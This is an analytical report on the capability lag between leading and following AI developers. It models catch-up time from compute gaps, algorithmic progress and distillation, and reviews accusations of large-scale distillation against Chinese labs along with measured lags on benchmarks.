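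Pilz and colleagues' basic model assumes that everyone's spending stays constant. They then drop that assumption and note that the largest investors have raised their spending fastest, which widens their lead. The gap can therefore grow even if everyone has equal access to new methods.

### How long does catching up take?

The access effect gives a rough catch-up time. Suppose the follower's largest training run today uses C FLOP and the leader's uses R times as much. Efficiency rises g-fold a year, and the follower makes its runs h times larger each year. After T years, the follower's effective compute is C × (g × h)^T. It reaches the leader's present level when that equals R × C:

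(g × h)^T = R

T = ln R ÷ ln(g × h)

With R = 10, g = 6 and no growth in the follower's compute, T is 2.30 ÷ 1.79 = 1.29 years, or about 15 months. The table gives T in months for other values, always with a tenfold gap.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Follower's compute constant | Doubles each year | Grows fivefold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times (Epoch AI's older estimate) | 25 | 15 | 10 |
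| 6 times (Ho and colleagues) | 15 | 11 | 8 |
| 16 times (MIRI's median) | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 60 times (MIRI's weighted average) | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The estimates of efficiency differ by a factor of twenty, but the catch-up times in each column differ by less than a factor of four because the calculation takes a logarithm. The catch-up times differ least for a follower that is also buying a lot of chips.

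The last column describes a follower whose compute grows about as fast as the leaders' has. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by 0.55 a year, of which better methods account for about 0.30. With k at 0.168, the remaining 0.25 implies that the leaders' training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year. A follower with a constant budget doesn't quite fit the first column, since Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years as chips improve. That makes h about 1.4, and T about 13 months at a sixfold gain.

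Widening the compute gap also adds less delay than one might expect. At a sixfold gain with constant compute, doubling the gap adds between four and five months, whether from 5 to 10 or from 50 to 100. By Rhodium's figures, strict enforcement of export controls would raise the ratio of American to Chinese compute in 2027 from about 6 to 12, which by this formula would add less than five months. Unless a decisive moment is close, that may seem a short delay for a large diplomatic effort.

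T is the time the follower needs to reach where the leader is now. If both developers expand their compute at the same rate, the follower stays T years behind. If the leader's compute triples each year while the follower's only doubles, a tenfold gap becomes fifteenfold after a year, and the lag grows from 11 months to 13.

R is the ratio of the leader's training run to the follower's, which can be smaller than the ratio of their chips if the follower uses a larger share of its chips for final runs. MiniMax's share of spending for final runs was 2.4 times OpenAI's. A follower that did the same with a tenth of the leader's chips would have a training run about a fourth the size of the leader's, a gap that a sixfold annual gain in efficiency would offset in under ten months. The follower would also have less compute left for experiments, but the formula ignores this. The formula also assumes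 that efficiency rises by the same factor at every scale of training and, most importantly, that the follower gets each new method as soon as the leader does.

### How quickly methods spread

Suppose the follower gets each method d years late. The formula becomes:

T = (ln R + d × ln g) ÷ ln(g × h)

If the follower's compute is constant, the delay adds its full length to T. If its compute doubles each year, a six-month delay adds a little over four months, because the extra chips make up for some of it. Put another way, if efficiency improves sixfold a year, a six-month delay leaves the follower about 2.4 times less efficient, so a tenfold gap in compute works like a 24-fold gap.

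Developers used to publish most of what they learned. Pilz and colleagues contrast OpenAI's 2019 account of GPT-2, which described the model's design, data and training, with its 2023 report on GPT-4, which gave almost none of this. Methods now spread mainly through leaks, researchers who change jobs, and people who work them out independently.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning, which trains a model to work through a problem at length before it answers, is the one large innovation whose spread outsiders can roughly follow. Within months of OpenAI's first reasoning model, DeepSeek had one that seemed to match it. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that Anthropic, which had more resources than DeepSeek, took much longer. OpenAI's rate of progress on the ECI roughly doubled in the second half of 2024, and Anthropic's did so only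 in late 2025. If both changes came from reasoning models, Anthropic got the full benefit about a year after OpenAI, even though it had plenty of compute and very good researchers. AI was by then also helping Anthropic's staff with their work, which could explain its speedup instead, so the one-year delay is a guess. Still, it shows that a company can know roughly what a competitor did without being able to do it well, as Pakistan found with its stolen centrifuge plans.

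Data spreads even less freely than ideas. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models on different pairings of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data had improved efficiency 12-fold over the period and better recipes only 3.7-fold. Any follower can download these public collections, but the leaders also pay billions of dollars for their own data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning. A follower can't get that data by reading a paper or hiring an engineer.

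If the two gains multiply, public methods and data together improved efficiency about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. A follower improving at that rate, with a tenfold gap and constant compute, would need more than three and a half years to reach the leader's present level. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for a serious developer, because the experiment was small and left out post-training.

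Some newer methods may not have spread at all. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for how well 13 of its pre-trained models predict a fixed sample of its own code. The error measure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Capability scores haven't sped up to match. OpenAI may have found better methods or just put more compute into pre-training, and outsiders can't tell which from the error alone. Nesov guesses that new techniques raised effective compute about threefold. If so, a follower without them would face a gap three times as large as a count of chips suggests.

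### Finding the methods alone

A follower that gets nothing from the leader needs compute to discover better algorithms itself. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt in which a follower with as many good researchers as the leader but a tenth of the research compute makes progress at 35 percent of the leader's rate. If the leader's efficiency rises sixfold a year, the follower's rises by a factor of 6^0.35, or about 1.9.

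That happens to be the same rate as in Patel and Han's experiment, and it gives almost the same answer. With constant compute, the follower would need three and a half years instead of 15 months. With compute that doubled each year, it would need 21 months instead of 11. Real followers fall somewhere between these cases. Hearing about every method at once, rather than none, saves a follower with constant compute more than two years, while halving its chips would delay it by less than five months. On these numbers, a leader trying to stay ahead would gain more by keeping its methods secret than by denying followers chips, though denying them chips also slows their research.

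### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some methods help large training runs much more than small ones, so a follower with little compute benefits less from them. Earlier work estimated that better algorithms made pre-training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to reproduce that gain by removing important innovations from small models one at a time and measuring how much worse the models became. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a 10-fold gain. Others they found in the literature added less than another factor of 10, leaving most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

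They then varied the amount of training compute. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was 6.3 times as compute-efficient as an older design called the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Over that range, each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the advantage by about 2.6. Extrapolating to 10²³ FLOP and including a few other improvements gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold. Most of it came from the Transformer and from a 2022 finding that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. A good part of the apparent progress in algorithms therefore came from developers using more compute with these two improvements.

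This extrapolation covers more than six orders of magnitude, since none of the LSTM experiments went above 10¹⁷ FLOP. It also can't explain why capabilities kept rising over the past year while training compute grew little. Epoch AI thinks better data is the more likely reason, and Anthropic's disclosure also suggests this.

If much of the measured gain came from growing compute, a follower whose compute stays constant won't get all of it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example that was meant for a different question but applies here too. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to produce the second model, so the new methods appear to be 3.3 times as efficient. But at the 2025 scale, the old methods would need only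 2.5 times as much compute to match the new ones. At a gain of 2.5 times a year, a follower with constant compute and a tenfold gap would need 30 months to catch up, compared with 23 months at 3.3 times a year.

The penalty is probably modest for a large follower. Davidson's other invented case is a method that improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4-fold at 10²⁵. If the improvement grows by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute, a developer working at 10²⁴ FLOP still gets a 3.1-fold gain. A university laboratory working at 10²⁰ gets almost nothing, and might reasonably conclude the method wasn't worth pursuing. Scale-dependence therefore does more to keep small groups out than to hold back companies like Alibaba or DeepSeek, at least once a method is known. Discovery is harder for everyone with little compute, because a method's value may not show up in the experiments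 they can run.

### DeepSeek and innovation under scarcity

Scarcity can also push a follower to find methods that the leader has less reason to look for. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, a version of the H100 sold in China whose connections to other chips ran at less than half the usual speed. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, passing the token through a few of many specialised parts, known as experts. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, and DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens:

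6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about a thirtieth of 10²⁶, and the run took less than two months.

Several of DeepSeek's methods worked around the limits of its chips. The model's experts are spread across different machines, so sending tokens to them creates heavy traffic over slow connections. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four machines and scheduled the work so that chips kept calculating while data was in transit. It also did most of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers to save time and memory.

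DeepSeek's best-known invention reduces the memory needed for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it. An ordinary model keeps a record of every earlier token and reads it all back each time it produces a new one, so long conversations use a lot of memory and bandwidth. DeepSeek's version stores a compressed record and reconstructs what it needs. V3 stores 576 numbers per token in each layer, compared with 32,768 for ordinary attention of the same dimensions. This helps most on chips with little memory, and memory is now the main limit on Huawei's production.

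It is unclear how much of this DeepSeek owed to scarcity. The work on slow connections clearly addresses a problem that export controls created or made worse. But every developer wants attention that takes less compute, and Google researchers had built models out of experts years earlier. DeepSeek also needed compute to find out what worked. It estimated that training V3 cost about $5.6 million in rented chip time, and said this excluded its earlier research and experiments.

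DeepSeek then published its methods, so competitors with far more chips could use them too. A more efficient kind of attention, for example, helps the leader as well as the follower. To gain on the leader by invention alone, a follower needs methods that the leader doesn't already have and that either stay secret or help weak chips more than strong ones. DeepSeek's work on slow connections comes closest to helping weak chips more, since developers with unrestricted chips had less of that problem.

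## How much can a follower gain by copying the leader?

OpenAI and Anthropic publish much less than DeepSeek, so a follower has to learn from them in other ways. It can work out how the leader did something and build its own version. It can ask the leader's model questions and train on the answers (distillation). Or it can obtain the model's weights, the parameters that training produces, and run the model itself.

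A follower that rebuilds the leader's method gets it sooner, but still needs enough compute to use it. Distillation reduces the amount of compute the follower needs. If the follower has the weights of the leader's model, it can match that model without any training.

### Rebuilding what the leader has shown to be possible

In late 2020 Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a program that predicted the shapes of proteins far more accurately than earlier ones. Outsiders knew the broad outline of its design but not its details or how DeepMind had trained it. Epoch AI reports that a small academic team came fairly close to reproducing it within seven months. The team's program, RoseTTAFold, scored about 80 percent on a measure of how well predicted shapes match real ones, against 90 percent for AlphaFold 2. The team trained it on 64 chips for four weeks, using roughly half as much compute as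 DeepMind. DeepMind published its full method on the same day as the team's paper, so outsiders never had to close the remaining gap on their own.

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, followed a similar course. OpenAI announced it in September 2024, and several other developers had reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. Epoch also reports a rumour that Anthropic had a working version two weeks after the announcement, though Anthropic seems to have got the full benefit only much later. These times probably understate how far behind the followers were, because OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it.

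A follower gains partly by learning that an approach works. Before o1, a developer might have spent months on reinforcement learning for reasoning without getting a useful result. Afterwards, it could commit people and chips with more confidence, as the Livermore physicists could with their bomb design.

The details spread mostly through people, some of whom leave OpenAI for smaller developers such as Mistral AI in France. Occasionally people are accused of stealing them. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). But leaders also read followers' papers and hire their staff, and they pay better. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic,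 and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for lower prices in China, the American salaries are about twice as high.

In the catch-up formula, rebuilding can at most remove the delay before the follower gets each method. Even without that delay, a follower with a tenfold compute gap would need 15 months to reach the leader's present level if its compute stayed constant and efficiency rose sixfold a year. Epoch AI also doubts that borrowed methods can make up for a tenfold gap. It cites an economic study in which a 10 percent rise in research spending by companies working on similar technology raised a company's market value by 2 to 3 percent. Market value is a poor substitute for compute, but such a small effect gives little reason to expect a tenfold saving in compute.

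### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer collects questions or tasks, has a stronger model (the teacher) answer them, discards the poor answers and trains a weaker model (the student) to produce the rest. Learning from worked solutions takes much less computation than finding them by trial and error. In the original, stricter sense of distillation, the student also learns the probability that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Outside customers mostly see only the finished text, so in the current dispute "distillation" usually means training on text.

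A teacher can also write tasks for the student to practise on, or grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes Chinese developers using Claude models for both. Developers also distil their own models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, which is uncontroversial.

An early Chinese project used little data. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them, producing 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to improve a 72-billion-parameter model whose weights Alibaba had published. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, describes this project and quotes a former Alibaba engineer, who explains that the method appeals to developers with few chips because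 they can pay for an expensive answer once and reuse it many times.

The training step is remarkably cheap. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models with about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. For a student with 32 billion parameters, one pass through that data takes:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

That is less than a four-thousandth of the compute DeepSeek used to train V3. Under the assumptions of the three-week example, 350 B300-equivalents could supply it in under half an hour. But the students were Qwen2.5 models, which Alibaba had already trained on a huge amount of text. A follower without a good student model has to do that earlier training too, or download somebody else's model.

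### How much compute does distillation save?

The table gives results for R1 and four of its students. AIME is an American mathematics competition for school pupils, MATH is a collection of competition problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
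| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Small students gain much less from the same teacher. The smallest one still does well on MATH but gets only about a third of R1's score on AIME. Its GPQA score is even worse than it looks, because guessing among the four possible answers would get 25 percent. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could have the same broad abilities.

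The saving in compute also depends on the test. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 reduced the pre-training compute needed for a given MATH score by several orders of magnitude, but only several-fold for a given GPQA score. A developer can therefore save a great deal of compute if it cares about one narrow skill, but should expect to save less if it wants to match the leader on a broad range of skills. There is little evidence on how much less.

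Epoch AI tentatively concludes, mainly from two examples, that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Olmo 3, an open-weight model, outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of its training recipe, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, judging by how fast they run. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time, although mini models do noticeably worse on tests that require a lot of factual knowledge.

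A several-fold saving fits easily into the catch-up formula. If distillation reduces the compute needed by a factor of s, the follower has to make up a gap of R ÷ s instead of R:

T = ln(R ÷ s) ÷ ln(g × h)

Nobody has measured s for a frontier model with broad abilities, so this example uses 3 as an illustration. If the gap is tenfold, efficiency improves sixfold each year and the follower's compute stays constant, an s of 3 cuts T from 15 months to 8. If the follower's compute also grows fivefold each year, T falls from 8 months to 4. The table adds other values, in months.

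| Saving from distillation | Follower's compute constant | Doubles each year | Grows fivefold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 11 | 8 |
| 2 times | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 times | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 times | 3 | 2 | 2 |

A tenfold saving would reduce every figure to zero, so it matters a lot whether "several-fold" means three or ten. The shortest times in the table are too optimistic in any case, because a follower still has to collect the answers, prepare the data and do its own training. The formula also requires an estimate of g that excludes distillation, as Ho and colleagues' sixfold gain does. Using MIRI's higher estimates could count distillation twice.

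The saving from distillation applies once, whereas the gain from better algorithms accumulates every year. If the compute gap grew from tenfold to thirtyfold, a threefold saving would only return the follower to where it had been at tenfold without distillation. A follower that lost access to the leader's model would fall about seven months further behind if its compute stayed constant, more than the five months that a doubling of the compute gap would add.

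### Why a student can't take the lead

A follower that only distils can't overtake the leader, because it trains its model to reproduce what another model already does and can't begin until that model is available. The Shanghai researchers warned in their own paper that heavy reliance on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. In principle, a student model trained on several teachers could combine their strengths and beat each of them at something, but its developer would still have to wait for the teachers to be released.

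To go further, the follower has to do its own reinforcement learning. Nathan Lambert, a researcher Epoch AI cites, argues that a model needs its own large-scale trial and error to reason well across many kinds of tasks. That takes practice environments, engineers who can run them and a lot of compute. Distillation can give the follower a better starting point for this training, and it might then overtake the leader with a new method. Epoch AI sees no particular reason to expect the developer with less compute to find that method first.

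Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper in favour of tighter export controls, argues that followers need a minimum amount of compute to distil effectively. A few hundred chips can do the distillation step in minutes, so the claim can't be about that step alone. It is more plausible for the work before and after it, from training a capable student to the reinforcement learning that follows.

### Accusations against Chinese developers

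In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of breaching its terms by using more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models. Most of the exchanges came from MiniMax, which was still collecting answers when Anthropic noticed. When Anthropic released a new model during this period, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A follower can apparently switch to copying a better model within a day, even if it needs months to turn the answers into a product.

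Anthropic added larger figures in September. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026) reports that Anthropic also tied more than 23 million to Moonshot. The last column below converts exchanges into tokens by assuming 10,000 tokens per exchange, a guess by Lambert that Epoch AI used for MiniMax.

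| Company | When Anthropic reported it | Exchanges | Tokens, if each exchange has 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | 150,000 | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | 13 million | 130 billion |
| Moonshot | September 2026 | 23 million | 230 billion |
| Alibaba | September 2026 | 151 million | 1.5 trillion |

If the guess is even roughly right, the companies collected very different amounts of data. Alibaba would have collected about a tenth as many tokens as DeepSeek used to train V3. MiniMax's total is more than thirty times what DeepSeek needed to distil R1, and Lambert thinks that much data could meaningfully improve a model's later training. DeepSeek's own total is smaller than its R1 dataset, so the Claude exchanges in the February accusation can't have been a large part of its training data, though a few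 well-chosen examples may still have been useful.

On 8 September three American agencies, the NSA (signals intelligence), the FBI and CISA (cybersecurity), also accused six companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. They said that DeepSeek had used Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models since late 2024, and that its figure of $5.6 million for training V3 left out the cost of the data it obtained this way. They said only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns.

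A spokesman for China's embassy in Washington called the accusations a deliberate attack on the country's AI development, and the Chinese foreign ministry called them "groundless", according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*. None of the six companies responded to reporters' questions about the advisory. Chinese officials had been less dismissive at a private meeting in Chengdu in July. According to AsiaOne, they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, though they made no concrete commitments.

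It seems likely that these companies distilled American models on a large scale. Anthropic has a commercial interest in saying so, but three government agencies have made similar accusations, and Chinese researchers have published papers about training on OpenAI's outputs. Some outside evidence comes from the words and phrases that different models overuse, which suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this evidence, and has heard similar suggestions that Anthropic trained its models on DeepSeek's data.

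It is harder to say how much of the Chinese developers' progress distillation explains. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms and data. Osmonbekov quotes an analyst who credits more efficient forms of attention, and DeepSeek's published work on memory supports that view. In the illustration with a threefold saving, distillation takes 7 months off a 15-month lag, and the other 8 months still depend on compute and methods. Calling distillation "the core" seems too strong in that case, though it would be fair if the saving were sixfold.

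### What leaders have done about it

The leader's simplest defence is to withhold its best models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners. A follower can't learn from answers it never sees, but the leader also earns less from a model that few people can use. OpenAI sells access but withholds what it calls protected reasoning, the model's internal record of how it worked through a task. A follower can learn more from this record than from the final answer. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September, describes an attempt, which began in early July, to extract this reasoning.

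Since June, Anthropic has also switched to the older Opus 4.8 to answer requests when its systems suspect that somebody is distilling Fable 5, so the follower learns from a weaker model. Anthropic first applied such safeguards without telling users. After complaints, it made the switch visible and apologised, WinBuzzer (2026) reports. Three months later, the American agencies recommended that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, which is closer to Anthropic's original policy. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers suspected by mistake would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

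For its newest models, Anthropic no longer lets developers who build on Claude edit earlier parts of a conversation around a record of the model's reasoning, though it acknowledges that such editing has legitimate uses. None of these measures prevents all copying. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one case of illicit distillation that involved its most capable classes of models.

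The government has mostly left it to the companies to stop distillation attacks. The White House issued a memo, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill against the attacks. But *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List for distillation. Distillation itself isn't illegal, and Anthropic wants Congress to say clearly that distillation attacks are illegal.

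The companies' defences may have begun to work. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. A person familiar with the matter partly blamed better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The same person said the new American limits on renting chips could delay the model until the first quarter of 2027 or later. A delay of a few months roughly matches the formula's prediction for a follower that lost a twofold or threefold saving, but one anonymous source isn't enough to establish how much of the delay came from each cause.

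After OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to copy, Moonshot reportedly began distilling models from Google and Meta. This suggests that a leader gains little time by protecting its own model if its nearest competitors don't protect theirs, since a follower can learn from any model better than its own. Moonshot seems to have no such substitute for chips. It expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, which would delay the next, Kimi K4, until around the middle of 2027.

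### Obtaining the weights

A follower that obtains the leader's weights doesn't need the compute used to train the model, which is why Sastry and colleagues find no nuclear parallel. The Soviet Union and Pakistan both stole nuclear secrets but still had to make their own fissile material. To save as much, a state would have to steal a finished bomb, and that theft would give it only one weapon.

The weights are also easy to move. At one byte per parameter, the 671 billion parameters of DeepSeek's V3 take up 671 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A follower that copies a model's weights cuts its catch-up time for that model's capability to zero, however large the compute gap.

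A follower with the weights could also distil the model as much as it liked. It would see the full probabilities for every token, and the leader couldn't refuse its questions or give it worse answers. But it wouldn't get the training data, the code or the record of failed experiments, so it might not know how to make the next model. The leader would already be working on that model, and to keep up the follower would need either its own compute and methods or to steal the weights again.

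The accusations against the six Chinese companies concern models' outputs, not their weights. But stealing weights is often unnecessary, because some developers publish theirs for anyone to download. The Shanghai team could work with a 72-billion-parameter model only because Alibaba had already paid to train it. A university or a small country gains much more from published weights than it could from distillation. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gain less, because they made many of the best open-weight models themselves, and these models trail the frontier.

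How long followers can keep getting new model weights for free depends on a few companies. Meta argued for publishing weights in 2024 but has since moved away from it. Baidu moved toward publishing after DeepSeek released R1, while Alibaba publishes most of its models but keeps the best ones closed. A developer that stops publishing can't recall copies of the models it has already released.

Anyone who downloads or steals a model still needs chips to run it. By the earlier rule of thumb, V3 needs about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token. If a B300 achieves 10 percent of its theoretical 8-bit speed, it can produce about 6,000 tokens a second. One server with eight of these chips could then supply about 4,200 people with a million tokens a day each, which is plenty for a research institute or a spy agency. Supplying 100 million people at the same rate would take about 190,000 chips.

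## Do measured lags follow the compute gap?

If compute sets the pace in AI, the developers with the most chips should lead, and the others should trail by more months the less compute they have. Chinese developers offer the best test, since they have about a tenth of the compute of their American rivals and compete with them on the same tasks. But estimates of their lag vary widely, from about two months to about eight for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, a model from spring 2026.

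### How to measure a lag

A capability lag is the time between the leader reaching a level of performance and a follower reaching it. Researchers measure it by looking up when the leader first reached the follower's score on a common scale, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

Moonshot, for example, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier* (scaling01, 2026) estimates K3's ECI score at 155.5 from early benchmark results. That is between the scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3-Codex from 5 February and GPT-5.4 Pro from 5 March, which implies a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. K3's score is much closer to the older model's, so the best single estimate is near the top of that range.

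This method depends on when companies happen to release models. scaling01 prefers to fit a trend line through each country's best models and measure the gap between the lines, which gives 6.1 months for the same date. A trend line smooths out the effect of release timing, but it can also hide a real change of pace.

Both figures are backward-looking lags, which measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. A forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. If scaling01's trend lines hold, Chinese models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, by March 2027, a forward lag of 11 months. The two kinds of lag are equal only if both sides keep improving at the same rate, and the forward lag is always partly a forecast.

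### Estimates from 2023 to mid-2026

The longest record comes from Epoch AI, which compared American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from 2023 to about the end of 2025. Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In a separate Epoch AI comparison, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 4 months since January 2026.

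The seven-month and four-month lags cover different groups of models, so they don't show that the lag fell. Epoch AI had earlier put the average lag for open-weight models at three months, so on that measure it hasn't shrunk. The four-month figure also comes with an average gap of 8 ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Converting points into months at that rate would give a lag twice as long as Epoch's.

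The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests of Chinese models. CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering software, cybersecurity, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning, with the same limits on computation for every model. It then placed the models on one scale using the ECI's formula without a separate slope for each benchmark. V4 Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. Each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 percent of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. V4 Pro performed about as well overall as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

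DeepSeek itself estimated a lag of 3 to 6 months. CAISI read the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report as showing V4 Pro level with American models released only two months earlier.

In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag for the next strong Chinese model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, and its overall capabilities were similar to GPT-5.2's, released the previous December. In cybersecurity, it matched a model released in February. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, also found the lag in cybersecurity shrinking. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

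The shortest lags come from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and averages their scores. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI* matches each record-setting open model with the earliest closed model that had the same index score. The lag was nearly ten months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, but only two to three and a half months for the best open models of spring 2026. The table compares the available estimates for three models, in months.

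| Model | Artificial Analysis index | ECI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 2.2 | | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 3.4 | | 6 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 1.2 to 1.6 | 4.4 to 5.3 | |

The answer depends more on the choice of test than on the choice of model. According to scaling01, agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, and Chinese developers are particularly good at these. The ECI and CAISI's scale give more weight to success on tasks that few models can do.

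### Leaderboards and percentages

Some of the most widely reported comparisons rank models by votes and don't measure time. On the website Arena, people vote between two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Stanford researchers found near-parity between American and Chinese models on a leaderboard of this kind. When K3 came out, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of building web pages. In the broader text ranking, K3 finished ahead of Anthropic's previous flagship.

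Votes are a reasonable guide to what people like, but many everyday requests are too easy to reveal the difference between a very good model and a slightly better one. Voters also can't easily judge a difficult proof or a long program. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older. K3's lag therefore ranged from zero to more than seven months, depending on the subject.

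Financial analysts often give the gap as a percentage of the score. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that the gap fell from 9 percent in May to 6 percent in June, after averaging 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. China Daily is state-owned, but the bigger problem is that a gap measured in percentage points shrinks as models approach full marks, even if the follower is no closer in time. Raising a score from 90 to 95 percent roughly doubles a model's odds of success, and so does raising it from 50 to 68.

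### Why published lags are probably too short

Developers can train models on tasks similar to the tests they expect, or on leaked test questions, whether by accident or on purpose. Scores then rise by more than the models' general ability. If followers do this more than leaders, the lag looks shorter than it is. Unpublished tests help reveal the problem, so lag estimates based on them are usually longer.

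CAISI's results show this kind of pattern. On GPQA, a public science test, V4 Pro scored 90 percent, against 91 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 96 for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent, against 60 for Opus 4.6 and 78 for GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 did slightly worse than V4 Pro on PortBench, although Z.ai had placed its coding ability between that of two Anthropic models released less than two months apart, the newer of which was three weeks old. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance, so it didn't pick the ones where Chinese models did badly.

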